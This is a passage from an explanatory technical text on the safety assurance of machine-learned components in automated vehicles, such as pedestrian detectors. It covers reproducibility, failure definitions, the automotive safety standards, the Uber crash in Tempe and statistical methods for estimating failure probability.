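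Rounding also has the most influence on scores near a threshold of 0.5. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation mattered for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and was negligible near 0 or 1. Detectors commonly compute their scores with a similar formula. A small change $\Delta$ in the logit then changes a score $s$ by about $s(1-s)\Delta$, so a change of 0.001 moves a score of 0.5 by 0.00025 but a score of 0.99 by only about 0.00001.

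The large percentages for language models don't apply to a detector, though. A language model reads its own earlier tokens before it writes the next one, so one flip can change the rest of the text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 512-token texts with a reference run. The texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost none matched for long afterwards. The detector processes each image separately, so one flip doesn't affect its next output.

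In a car, the batch size never changes if the detector always processes one image at a time. But if six cameras share a processor and the program batches whatever images have arrived, a delay in one camera can change how the processor adds up the numbers for another camera's image. Hardware differences are a problem for almost every developer, because the chip in the car is rarely the GPU on which they trained and tested the detector. For test results from a data centre to count as evidence about the car, engineers should rerun at least some of the tests on the car's chip.

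In a real-time system, timing can also affect which images the detector processes. At 30 images a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. Suppose the detector usually needs 25 milliseconds per image, but takes 40 when another program is using the same processor. When it takes 40, it isn't ready for the next image, which the system may skip. If an engineer later replays the recorded drive on an idle computer, the detector processes every image, and the tracker may produce a different result. The detector's function is deterministic, but the system gave it different images in the two runs. To reproduce the drive, the engineer needs a log of which images the detector processed and when.

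### Making the results repeatable, and what it costs

Developers can make training more repeatable with little effort by fixing every seed, recording the versions of all the software, and keeping the hardware the same. They can also set libraries such as PyTorch to use only deterministic routines, though Yuan and colleagues note that results can vary in practice even then. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) replaced the random starting weights with fixed patterns and the shuffling with a fixed schedule, and one of its networks was then identical to the last bit across independent runs. In another network, replacing the atomic additions slowed training by only 1 percent. Many developers accept a weaker standard. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) calls a model reproducible if the same setup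 produces comparable results, which need not be identical.

Making training repeatable doesn't stop the resulting model from depending on the data. In the medical study, changing the order of the batches gave a standard deviation of 0.005 over 20 runs. Training on different portions of the data gave 0.012, although this estimate rests on only three portions. A developer who fixes every seed will get the same model again, but the procedure could have produced many others.

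For inference, the simplest remedy is to use 32-bit numbers. According to Yuan and colleagues, this makes flips rare but does not eliminate them, and it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Batch-invariant routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which prevents the flips that batching causes. Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds for 1,000 short texts with its improved version of these routines and 26 seconds without them. Zhao and colleagues measured larger slowdowns. Output per second fell by up to 74 percent, and one step of text generation for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

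Researchers have since found faster ways to get repeatable results. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most fast routines already give repeatable results as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates text. This brought the step down to 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast routines, recompute the tokens in fixed-size blocks, and go back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and users who don't need repeatable text avoid the extra computation.

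Slower computation can be a safety problem in a car. If repeatable routines slowed the detector as much as Thinking Machines' routines slowed its language model, the detector's processing time would rise from the usual 25 milliseconds to 40, and it would start skipping images. But a detector in a car should be easier to make repeatable than a server for language models, because the image size and the number of cameras are fixed, and engineers can choose one routine for each operation and prevent the autotuner from changing it. With a constant batch size, they may not need batch-invariant routines.

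Each of these methods leaves something out. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover a change of hardware, routine version or number format. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues fixed the order of additions for the largest part of the computation, which then gave identical bits on all three of their GPUs. They left some smaller routines unchanged, and in one test those altered one token out of 381,426. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable routines don't help if the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results gives them different inputs. A bit flip in the hardware can also change a result.

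Engineers also have to make sure that the input really is the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt contained the current date. When tests ran past midnight, results appeared to differ between GPUs for up to 37.6 percent of the prompts, but these differences disappeared once they fixed the date.

### Repeatable mistakes

Repeatability doesn't make a model more accurate. In one of the tests by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, a small language model solved MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on three types of GPU. With the fixed order of additions, it wrote identical text on all three and scored 87.2 percent, getting the same 64 problems wrong each time.

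The person in the dark coat is a similar case. Their score of 0.31 is too far below the threshold for any rounding difference to have lifted it over.

Repeatability can hide a weakness. When a detector finds a pedestrian in some runs and misses them in others, the inconsistency alerts engineers to a score close to the threshold. Once the computation is repeatable, the same pedestrian may score 0.5001 every time against a threshold of 0.5, and the detector will pass every test even though slightly weaker light would make it miss them. Engineers won't notice this if they record only whether the detector found the pedestrian, so they should also record the score.

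## When an output counts as a failure

A failure is a departure from correct service, so someone has to decide what the correct output is before anyone can count failures. The developers of a learned component have usually left part of that decision open. If a pedestrian detector gives a person in a dark coat a score of 0.31 and the car does not brake, almost everyone would call that a failure, because the detector's service is to find pedestrians and it missed one. It is less clear whether the same score is a failure for someone half hidden by a bus shelter 90 metres away, or for a mannequin in a shop window.

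### A task given by examples

A programmer who writes a routine to convert miles into kilometres can specify the correct output for every input in one line. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers such a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. Training data take the place of detailed requirements, but a hundred thousand labelled images specify the correct output only for those images. For every other image, the developers rely on the model to generalise as they intended.

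The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a detector misses 30 of the 1,000 pedestrians labelled in a test, and engineers then find that six of those 30 are posters and mannequins labelled by mistake. The detector then missed 24 of 994 real people, which is 2.4 percent instead of 3. Its outputs haven't changed, but six of them no longer count as failures. Such mistakes do more damage in the training set, because training adjusts the weights to reproduce them.

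Other labels are disputed. Two careful people may disagree about whether a child on a scooter or a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and a sharper photograph would not settle the question because they disagree about what "pedestrian" means.

Developers can narrow the gap by writing down more of what they want. According to Burton, a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" has to state what makes something a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. He puts such requirements in the form of a contract:

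$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G\big(i, M(i)\big)$$

For every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$, the output $M(i)$ must meet the guarantee $G$. For the pedestrian detector, the input might be a sequence of images, and $A$ might be that the street is lit and the person is within 40 metres and at least half visible. $G$ might be that the detector never misses the person in more than ten successive images. Under this contract, the detector fails if it misses the person in 60 successive images while $A$ holds, but not if it misses them in only one.

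The contract still contains the word "person", so engineers need labelled images to check it and face all the problems of labels. Burton also accepts that nobody can prove that the contract holds for every possible input, so engineers have to infer this from tests and other evidence.

### Vague domains, accuracy and traceability

Some of this difficulty comes from the subject matter and would remain even if people did the detector's job. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a critique of an international guidance document on artificial intelligence in functional safety, proposes terms for describing it. The paper defines a domain as a collection of types of object with explicit properties, relations and operations, together with a language for making assertions about them. A domain is precise to the extent that questions in that language have determinate real-world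 answers, and otherwise vague. Whole-number addition is a precise domain, while the domain of things found on a street is partly vague because it includes things such as scooters and mannequins.

Ladkin uses "model" for any computational way of answering questions in a domain, and a model is as precise or vague as its domain. He calls a model accurate to the extent that its answers agree with the real-world answers, and traceable to the extent that it can output, on request, a chain of reasoning that shows its answers are correct or justified.

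These properties can occur separately. In Ladkin's scheme, a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, is precise but may be inaccurate, while a neural network that reads medical scans is vague but may still be accurate. In his scan example, the network first translates pixels into parts of the anatomy, which a doctor can check fairly precisely. It then marks areas of concern, which is a vaguer task. If it outputs the anatomy it has identified along with the marked areas, it is traceable despite being vague.

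In this scheme, accuracy is agreement with the real-world answers, but in a vague domain some questions have none. For the scans, Ladkin relies on experience and on agreement with expert judgements and outcomes, but experts can disagree or make the same mistake. The phrase "in so far as" limits the problem, because vagueness is a matter of degree. Anyone standing on the pavement would have agreed that there was a person in a dark coat on the road. Most misses that matter for safety are probably that clear, so engineers can call them failures without first deciding how to classify a scooter rider.

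Ladkin also connects accuracy with hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm. He thinks engineers need to know which queries other parts of the system send to the model, and whether they can argue that the model answers those queries accurately. This can narrow the problem. A braking function mostly depends on whether something solid is in the way, and that question has a determinate answer far more often than whether the object is a pedestrian.

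### Looking for the fault

Once engineers agree that a miss was a failure, they will want to find the fault, the dormant cause whose removal would have prevented it.

The weights fit this description best. They do no harm at noon. At dusk, the image of the dark coat activates them, the intermediate values inside the network go wrong (the error), and the detector outputs a score of 0.31 (its failure). However, this does not identify which part of the network to repair. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a position paper on models that control robots, addresses this gap. Methods for analysing the inside of a network mostly establish general claims about which concepts it encodes, whereas an accident investigator needs to know which internal parts caused a particular malfunction, and to what degree. The paper attributes the gap mainly to badly posed causal questions and less to the methods.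 It also notes that retraining the whole model is costly and may not remove the fault.

The training data included few people in dark coats at dusk. This gap is better described as the cause of the fault than as the fault itself, because the data are not in the car and nothing on the road can activate a missing image. The chain of faults and failures can also run through development. The people who collected the images failed to deliver what training needed, and their failure became a fault in the training process.

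Showing that the training data caused a failure also takes more evidence than engineers might expect. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 detectors trained on the same images found the person. If the developers add images taken at dusk, retrain once and get a detector that finds the person, they have shown very little, because the new detector had a 60 percent chance of doing so without the extra images. They would have a good case that the original data was at fault if they trained another hundred detectors with the new images and 95 of them found the person.

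The same hundred detectors can also be used to argue that the fault lies in the training procedure. They share their data and requirements, and the 40 that miss the person differ from the 60 that do not only in their seed. But it would be odd to call a seed faulty when its detector may well find other people whom the rest miss. Ladkin suggests a more sensible place to look for the fault. He writes that, intuitively, one wants a network to make the same decisions whatever the order of its training data, a property he calls commutative invariance. By that standard, the fault is the procedure's dependence on order, but ordinary training routinely fails to meet the standard, even when the resulting detector works well.

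If the requirements did not cover dusk, nobody had a reason to collect images taken at dusk, and the fault is in the specification, much as it was on Ariane 5. Rewriting the requirements changes nothing in the car until the developers act on them, so this fault is even further removed from the car than a fault in the data.

Finally, the developers may have promised good performance only in daylight, and the car maker may have left the braking function on after sunset. In that case the assumptions $A$ did not hold, so the detector did not break its contract. The fault is the decision to use the detector at dusk, and the car maker could have prevented the failure without changing the detector's weights.

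The five candidates are links in one chain, and because a fault is an "adjudged" cause, an investigator may call any of them the fault. The choice matters mainly because it determines who has to change something. The labels also depend on which standard the investigator follows. In the definitions that Khlaaf follows, the error comes before the fault and can be a human action that produces an incorrect result. Leaving out the dusk images is then the error and the flawed weights are the fault, which suits a learned component rather well. But an investigator who follows Avižienis and colleagues would use "error" for the wrong values inside the network, so two reports on the same accident could use the word for different things.

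### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The car industry has one standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another for hazards that arise although every part works as its developers built it, ISO 21448. The second standard calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which can be in the specification or the performance of the whole vehicle or one of its elements. Webinar slides by the software vendor Jama Software (2025) give the examples of a sensor that fails to detect objects in heavy rain or fog, and a road layout for which nobody designed or tested the system.

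*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a proposal for analysing automated driving, describes a sequence that starts with an insufficiency in an element of the vehicle. A combination of conditions in the driving scene, called the triggering condition, activates the insufficiency. The element then produces a hazardously wrong output, such as a missed object, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. For the pedestrian detector, the insufficiency is its tendency to give dark figures low scores in weak light, and the triggering condition is a dark coat at dusk. The wrong outputs are the 60 misses, and the hazardous behaviour is the car carrying on without braking.

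Burton's causal model starts one step earlier, with limitations in the training data or the network's architecture. These cause the insufficiency, and certain inputs uncover it. He also adds post-processing between the wrong output and the vehicle, for instance a plausibility check or a second, redundant calculation. In his model, a safety-related failure occurs only if post-processing does not compensate sufficiently for the wrong output, which can then lead to an unsafe action.

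In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for learned components and other artificial intelligence in cars. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and adds a conceptual model of errors and their causes. The model consists of a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. Jama Software's slides sort the causes of insufficiencies into problems with the data, such as a poor collection strategy, and problems with the design, such as how developers optimised the AI model's parameters.

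The specification addresses undesired vehicle behaviour from three sources, which ISO lists as "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". Any of the three could make the detector miss the same pedestrian. A damaged memory cell might corrupt one of the weights, which is a random hardware error. A programmer might have swapped the red and blue values passed from the camera to the network, which is a systematic error. Or the hardware and code may work correctly and the score may still be 0.31, which is an output insufficiency. An engineer can often tell these cases apart with two checks. Running the recorded image on a second processor with a clean copy of the weights would remove the effect of the memory cell, and checking the code around the network would expose the swapped colours. If neither check explains the miss, it is probably an output insufficiency.

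UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a testing and certification company, illustrates the chain with an animal that is missing from the training data. Suppose the car's developers extend the detector to large animals, and the animal is a moose:

1. The requirements list deer, wild boar, cattle and horses, but nobody thought of moose.
2. The developers therefore collect no images of moose, and the training set is incomplete.
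3. Training produces a detector that gives low scores to tall, dark bodies on thin legs. This insufficiency stays hidden as long as the cars drive in places without moose.
4. A moose walks onto a forest road at night. Its presence is the triggering condition.
5. The detector gives it a score of 0.2, and the tracker discards the detection.
6. The car continues at 80 kilometres per hour and may hit the animal.

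UL Solutions classes the omission of the moose as a specification insufficiency, but this depends on how the developers worded the requirements. If they had written "any animal heavier than 50 kilograms", the requirement would have covered the moose, and the same detector would have had a performance insufficiency. The wording therefore affects whether somebody must correct the requirements or the data team must meet them.

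Engineers can break the chain at several points. They could have reviewed the list of animals with someone from Sweden, or tested the detector on animals outside the list. On the road, a radar that reacts to any large object could trigger the brakes without recognising it as a moose.

### Wrong outputs and hazardous outputs

In step 5, the detector might instead have labelled the moose a horse with a score of 0.8. That output is also wrong, but the car would brake for a horse, so the mistake would do no harm. A test that counts wrong labels would count each output as one error.

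The distribution of misses also matters. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians, each visible in 60 successive images. Both detectors miss 1,800 of the 60,000 appearances, or 3 percent. The first scatters its misses, about two per person, and the tracker bridges the gaps. The second finds 970 people in every image and misses the other 30 in all 60. Only the second is likely to cause a collision, but both have the same miss rate per image. Burton therefore lists requirements that developers may need besides an average failure rate, including a maximum number of successive errors and an even spread of errors across kinds of input.

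How long a run of misses is too long depends on the distance. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake with deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. If a person stands still at distance $d$ in its path and the camera delivers 30 images a second, the detector can miss about

$$n = 30 \cdot \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v}$$

images before a collision becomes unavoidable. At 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. The detector can then miss 56 images of a person 40 metres away, 24 at 25 metres, and 2 at 15 metres. The true numbers are smaller, because the tracker and the brakes also take time. With the person in the dark coat 40 metres away, the run of 60 misses was slightly too long, and even with full braking from the next image onwards the car would have hit them at about 17 kilometres per hour. The contract's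 limit of ten successive misses leaves a margin at 25 metres but is useless at 15.

A false detection can be hazardous too. If the detector mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian, the car may brake hard and the driver behind may run into it. Developers who try to prevent missed detections can easily cause more false ones, and vice versa.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at about 45 miles (72 kilometres) per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of how the system classified her:

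| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
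| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her until the crash, so unlike the person in the dark coat, she was not missed. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. The label "vehicle" was wrong, and "bicycle" was disputable because she was pushing one. Most of the harm came from the changes between labels. Uber had designed the system to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so after each change it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. A steadier label, even a wrong one, would at least have preserved the record of her walking towards the car's lane.

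The car could still have stopped in time 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the system predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake and how abruptly braking could build up. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. By then, a collision was unavoidable within the braking limits, and the design did not allow full braking only to make a collision less severe. The system instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

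Several things in this sequence could be called the fault, although the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency of specification. Uber's system also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking while it was driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The NTSB named the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road, as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

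After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes. This fix works whether or not the classifier is a learned component. It makes wrong labels less hazardous without correcting them.

### Whether "insufficiency" only renames a design fault

An engineer trained on IEC 61508 might object that the car industry has only renamed systematic failure. The miss looks like one, since the detector repeats it every time and only a change such as retraining can stop it. Jama Software's slides support this objection by describing a functional insufficiency in ISO/PAS 8800 as "a systematic safety-related error of an AI component" with a cause in the data or the design. That description seems to conflict with ISO's own scope statement, which lists output insufficiencies and systematic errors as separate items.

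The objection is hard to answer as an account of causes. People chose the data and the network, and different choices might have saved the pedestrian. But the new name leads to different work, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, a perception component wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, the driver accepts the feature's offer to let go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

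Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. In the hypothetical case that Abbaspour and colleagues analyse, severe injuries, a rare situation and normal controllability give the lowest rating, which places no special safety requirements on the component. Under ISO 21448, however, engineers must still assess the remaining risk, because neither the severity nor the controllability rating is zero, and they may not dismiss it on the grounds that the situation is rare. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that engineers who stop at the ISO 26262 rating would overlook a hazard that can occur without broken hardware or faulty software.

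Whether a detector that misses 3 percent of pedestrians is insufficient depends on what the rest of the system needs. The same detector, with identical weights, may be adequate in a car with a good radar and inadequate in one without. Developers can lower the miss rate but can seldom bring it to zero, so they need a limit below which they accept the remaining misses. An unprotected number conversion, by contrast, is a defect in any rocket that can produce a number too large for it. A programmer can remove it completely, so developers would not normally set such a limit for it.

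Calling a known weakness a "limitation" rather than a failure could tempt a company to treat it as unavoidable. In the Tempe crash, however, the NTSB faulted Uber for not adequately managing the anticipated risk from its system's "functional limitations", which expressly included the system's inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path.

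## How a fixed model comes to have a probability of failure

If engineers replay the recorded images of the person in the dark coat, a frozen detector with a repeatable computation will miss the person with probability 1. The element of chance comes from the inputs, because nobody knows who will step in front of the car next, or in what light.

Suppose engineers store 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the detector fails on the same four in every run. If they pick one of the 1,000 at random, the detector will fail on it with probability 0.004. Whether it fails is now random, but only because the encounter was picked at random.

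This argument comes from the literature on software reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) states that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, so in one sense its reliability is meaningless. In use, however, a program receives inputs from a randomly varying environment and processes each one correctly or incorrectly, so its errors also occur at random. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly describes a program that starts with a finite number of faults and encounters them unpredictably. It cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

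The argument requires only a fixed function and random inputs, so it also applies to a learned component. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states that machine learning increases "apparent non-determinism" and that safety claims about it therefore have to be probabilistic. Whether such a probability makes the failures random in the sense of IEC 61508 is a separate question.

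### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a component meets in use. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the next input is $x$, the probability of failure on demand is

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} p(x)\,F(x)$$

where $F(x)$ is 1 if the output for $x$ is a failure and 0 if it is not. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the same sum for a neural network and equate it with the measure of that name in IEC 61508. The detector's weights affect only $F$, and the traffic affects only $p$.

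Engineers first have to decide what counts as one demand. For emergency braking, a natural choice is one encounter in which a pedestrian enters the car's path. Under the contract in the previous section, the detector fails if it misses the person in more than ten successive images. Such failures are rarer than single missed images, so the miss rates below are mostly lower than the 3 percent used earlier.

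Nobody can work out the sum term by term, because even a single image of 3 million colour values has $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. Engineers can instead group the encounters by conditions, measure the miss rate in each group, and weight it by the group's share of encounters:

| Conditions | Miss rate | Share in region A | Contribution in A | Share in region B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
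| Day | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 | 70% | 0.0007 |
| Night, dry | 0.01 | 9% | 0.0009 | 25% | 0.0025 |
| Night, rain | 0.2 | 1% | 0.0020 | 5% | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | 0.0038 | | 0.0132 |

The detector is three and a half times as likely to fail in region B as in region A, although its weights are the same in both. In region A, one encounter in a hundred happens in rain at night, but these encounters account for more than half of the failures.

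So a detector has a probability of failure only for a particular kind of use. Littlewood and Strigini say the same of conventional software. The reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The table allows a limited prediction of this kind if the miss rate within each row stays the same when the car moves to a new region.

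In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data the component receives in use. In the formula, this is a change in $p$. If only the shares of known conditions change, engineers can quickly recalculate the total. A new condition is harder to deal with. Suppose 2 percent of encounters in region A now take place in snow, where nobody has tested the detector, and the other shares shrink in proportion. The total is then between 0.0037, if the detector finds everyone in the snow, and 0.0237, if it finds no one. The shares can also stay the same while the conditions change, for instance if a city replaces its street lamps with dimmer ones.

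A car maker can change the profile on purpose. If it switches the function off in rain at night, the probability of failure in region A falls to about 0.0018 for the remaining encounters, but the driver has to deal with encounters in rain at night unaided.

The shares also have to be estimated, usually from a log of real use, and a short log contains few examples of rare conditions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of cooperating language models. Its method divides the demands into classes of similar difficulty, estimates a probability of failure for each class, and combines these estimates, allowing for uncertainty in the profile. To estimate the profile, it uses a model that in effect adds a few imaginary demands to the log without fixing which class they belong to. For the detector, suppose the log has 100 encounters, split 90, 9 and 1, and the engineers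 add two imaginary ones. If both are in daylight, the estimated probability of failure is 0.0037, and if both are in rain at night, it is 0.0076. With 10,000 logged encounters in the same proportions, both estimates round to 0.0038. The range between the two estimates reflects only the assumption about the imaginary encounters. When the log has only one encounter in rain at night, chance variation in what was logged adds much more uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses ranges of probabilities to assess language models.

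### Counting tests without a failure

Engineers can also estimate the probability of failure directly, by drawing encounters at random from the profile and counting failures. The best possible result is no failures at all. If the true probability of failure is $p$ and the tests are independent, the detector passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true value is below $p$, engineers need enough tests that a detector with a value of $p$ or more would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

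$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a claim of 0.001, this gives 2,995 tests. The detector in region A, with a failure probability of 0.0038, would fail about 11 of them on average and has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of passing them all. A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the required number of tests to about 4,740.

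IEC 61508 gives software no failure rate in its hardware calculations. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard nevertheless highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at safety integrity level 4, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Such a demonstration is difficult because the required failure rates are so low. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider that unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board. But by the rule above, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. For a target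 ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that a test run until the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

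$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand hours of perfect operation therefore justifies only an even bet on the next thousand.

There are more cars than aircraft. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would collect 3 billion hours in seven and a half years. But during those years the cars would already be on public roads, and the maker would have to leave the detector unchanged.

Testing is easier because emergency braking is rarely needed. If a pedestrian enters the car's path once in 100 hours, one failure in a billion hours corresponds to a probability of $10^{-7}$ per encounter, and engineers need 30 million failure-free encounters. At 25 milliseconds per image and 60 images per encounter, a thousand processors could replay that many recorded encounters in about 12 and a half hours. The obstacle is recording 30 million different encounters and establishing what the detector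 should have found in each.

Butler and Finelli noticed the same effect. They calculated that engineers would need only 16 days to test a system that receives one input a month, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They thought this was optimistic, partly because testers also need time to decide whether each answer is right.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle" used to judge each output. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, although other authors had credited them with figures such as $10^{-4}$. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about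 it.

### Three ways to miscount

At 30 images a second, a car collects 2,995 images in 100 seconds. If engineers counted every image as a test, one sunny street with a few pedestrians would be enough to claim a probability of failure below 0.001. The claim would be worthless, because neighbouring images show the same person in the same coat and light, and a detector that finds the person in one will almost certainly find them in the next. Statisticians can estimate how many independent tests $m$ related ones are worth:

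$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the results. With a correlation of 0.9, the 60 images of one encounter are worth 1.1 independent images.

Counting encounters instead of images removes most, but not all, of this problem. Fifty encounters on the same wet evening share the rain, the street lamps and perhaps a smear on the lens. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". It also derives cautious bounds that do not require independent tests. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) report the same clustering in records from real use and recommend statistical models in which the number of failures varies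 more than it would if failures were independent.

Engineers can also get the wrong miss rate by testing with a mix of encounters that doesn't match real traffic, even if they record every hit and miss correctly. A test set collected only by day gives the example detector a miss rate of 0.001, just over a quarter of its actual rate in region A. Developers often collect equal amounts of data for each category so that the model learns all of them well. If the test set were balanced in the same way, with a third of the encounters from each row of the table, the detector would miss 7 percent, about 18 times its rate in region A.

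A balanced test set is still useful if engineers keep the results for each condition separate and weight them afterwards. It can even be better than a random sample. Of 500 encounters drawn at random from region A, only about five would take place in rain at night, too few to measure the miss rate in the condition that causes most of the failures. With 500 encounters from rainy nights alone, engineers could measure that miss rate of 0.2 to within about 0.04.

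The count also becomes invalid when the detector changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. This rule is, if anything, more important for learned components. A programmer who corrects one line can often argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, but no one can argue this about a retrained detector, because retraining can change which people it misses.

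Replaying the 2,995 stored encounters on the new version takes little effort, but the result is hard to interpret if developers have used the old version's misses to improve the training data. The new version may then do better on the stored encounters than on new ones. To get a count as informative as the first, developers need encounters that had no influence on the retraining.

An alternative is to treat the whole series of versions as one process and extrapolate the trend. Reliability growth models do this for conventional software, but only for modest reliability targets. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often disappear first, so each further improvement takes longer. *Assessing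 the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies such models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars, whose software changed during the tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes growth models as showing only overall trends, so each version would still need some road testing of its own.

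### Bounds from the training data

All of this requires test data that played no part in training. A generalisation error bound, from statistical learning theory, uses the training data instead. Under such a bound, a model's true error rate is, with high probability, no larger than its error rate on the training data plus an extra term. The extra term is necessary because training picked the weights to do well on these examples, so the training error rate tends to be lower than the true one. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds in hazard analysis.

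A simple version shows where the term comes from. For a single function that somebody fixed before looking at the data, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Training, however, chooses from a whole set $H$ of possible functions after looking at the data. To be safe whichever function it chooses, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and the chance of an exception is then up to $|H|$ times larger. Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

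$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

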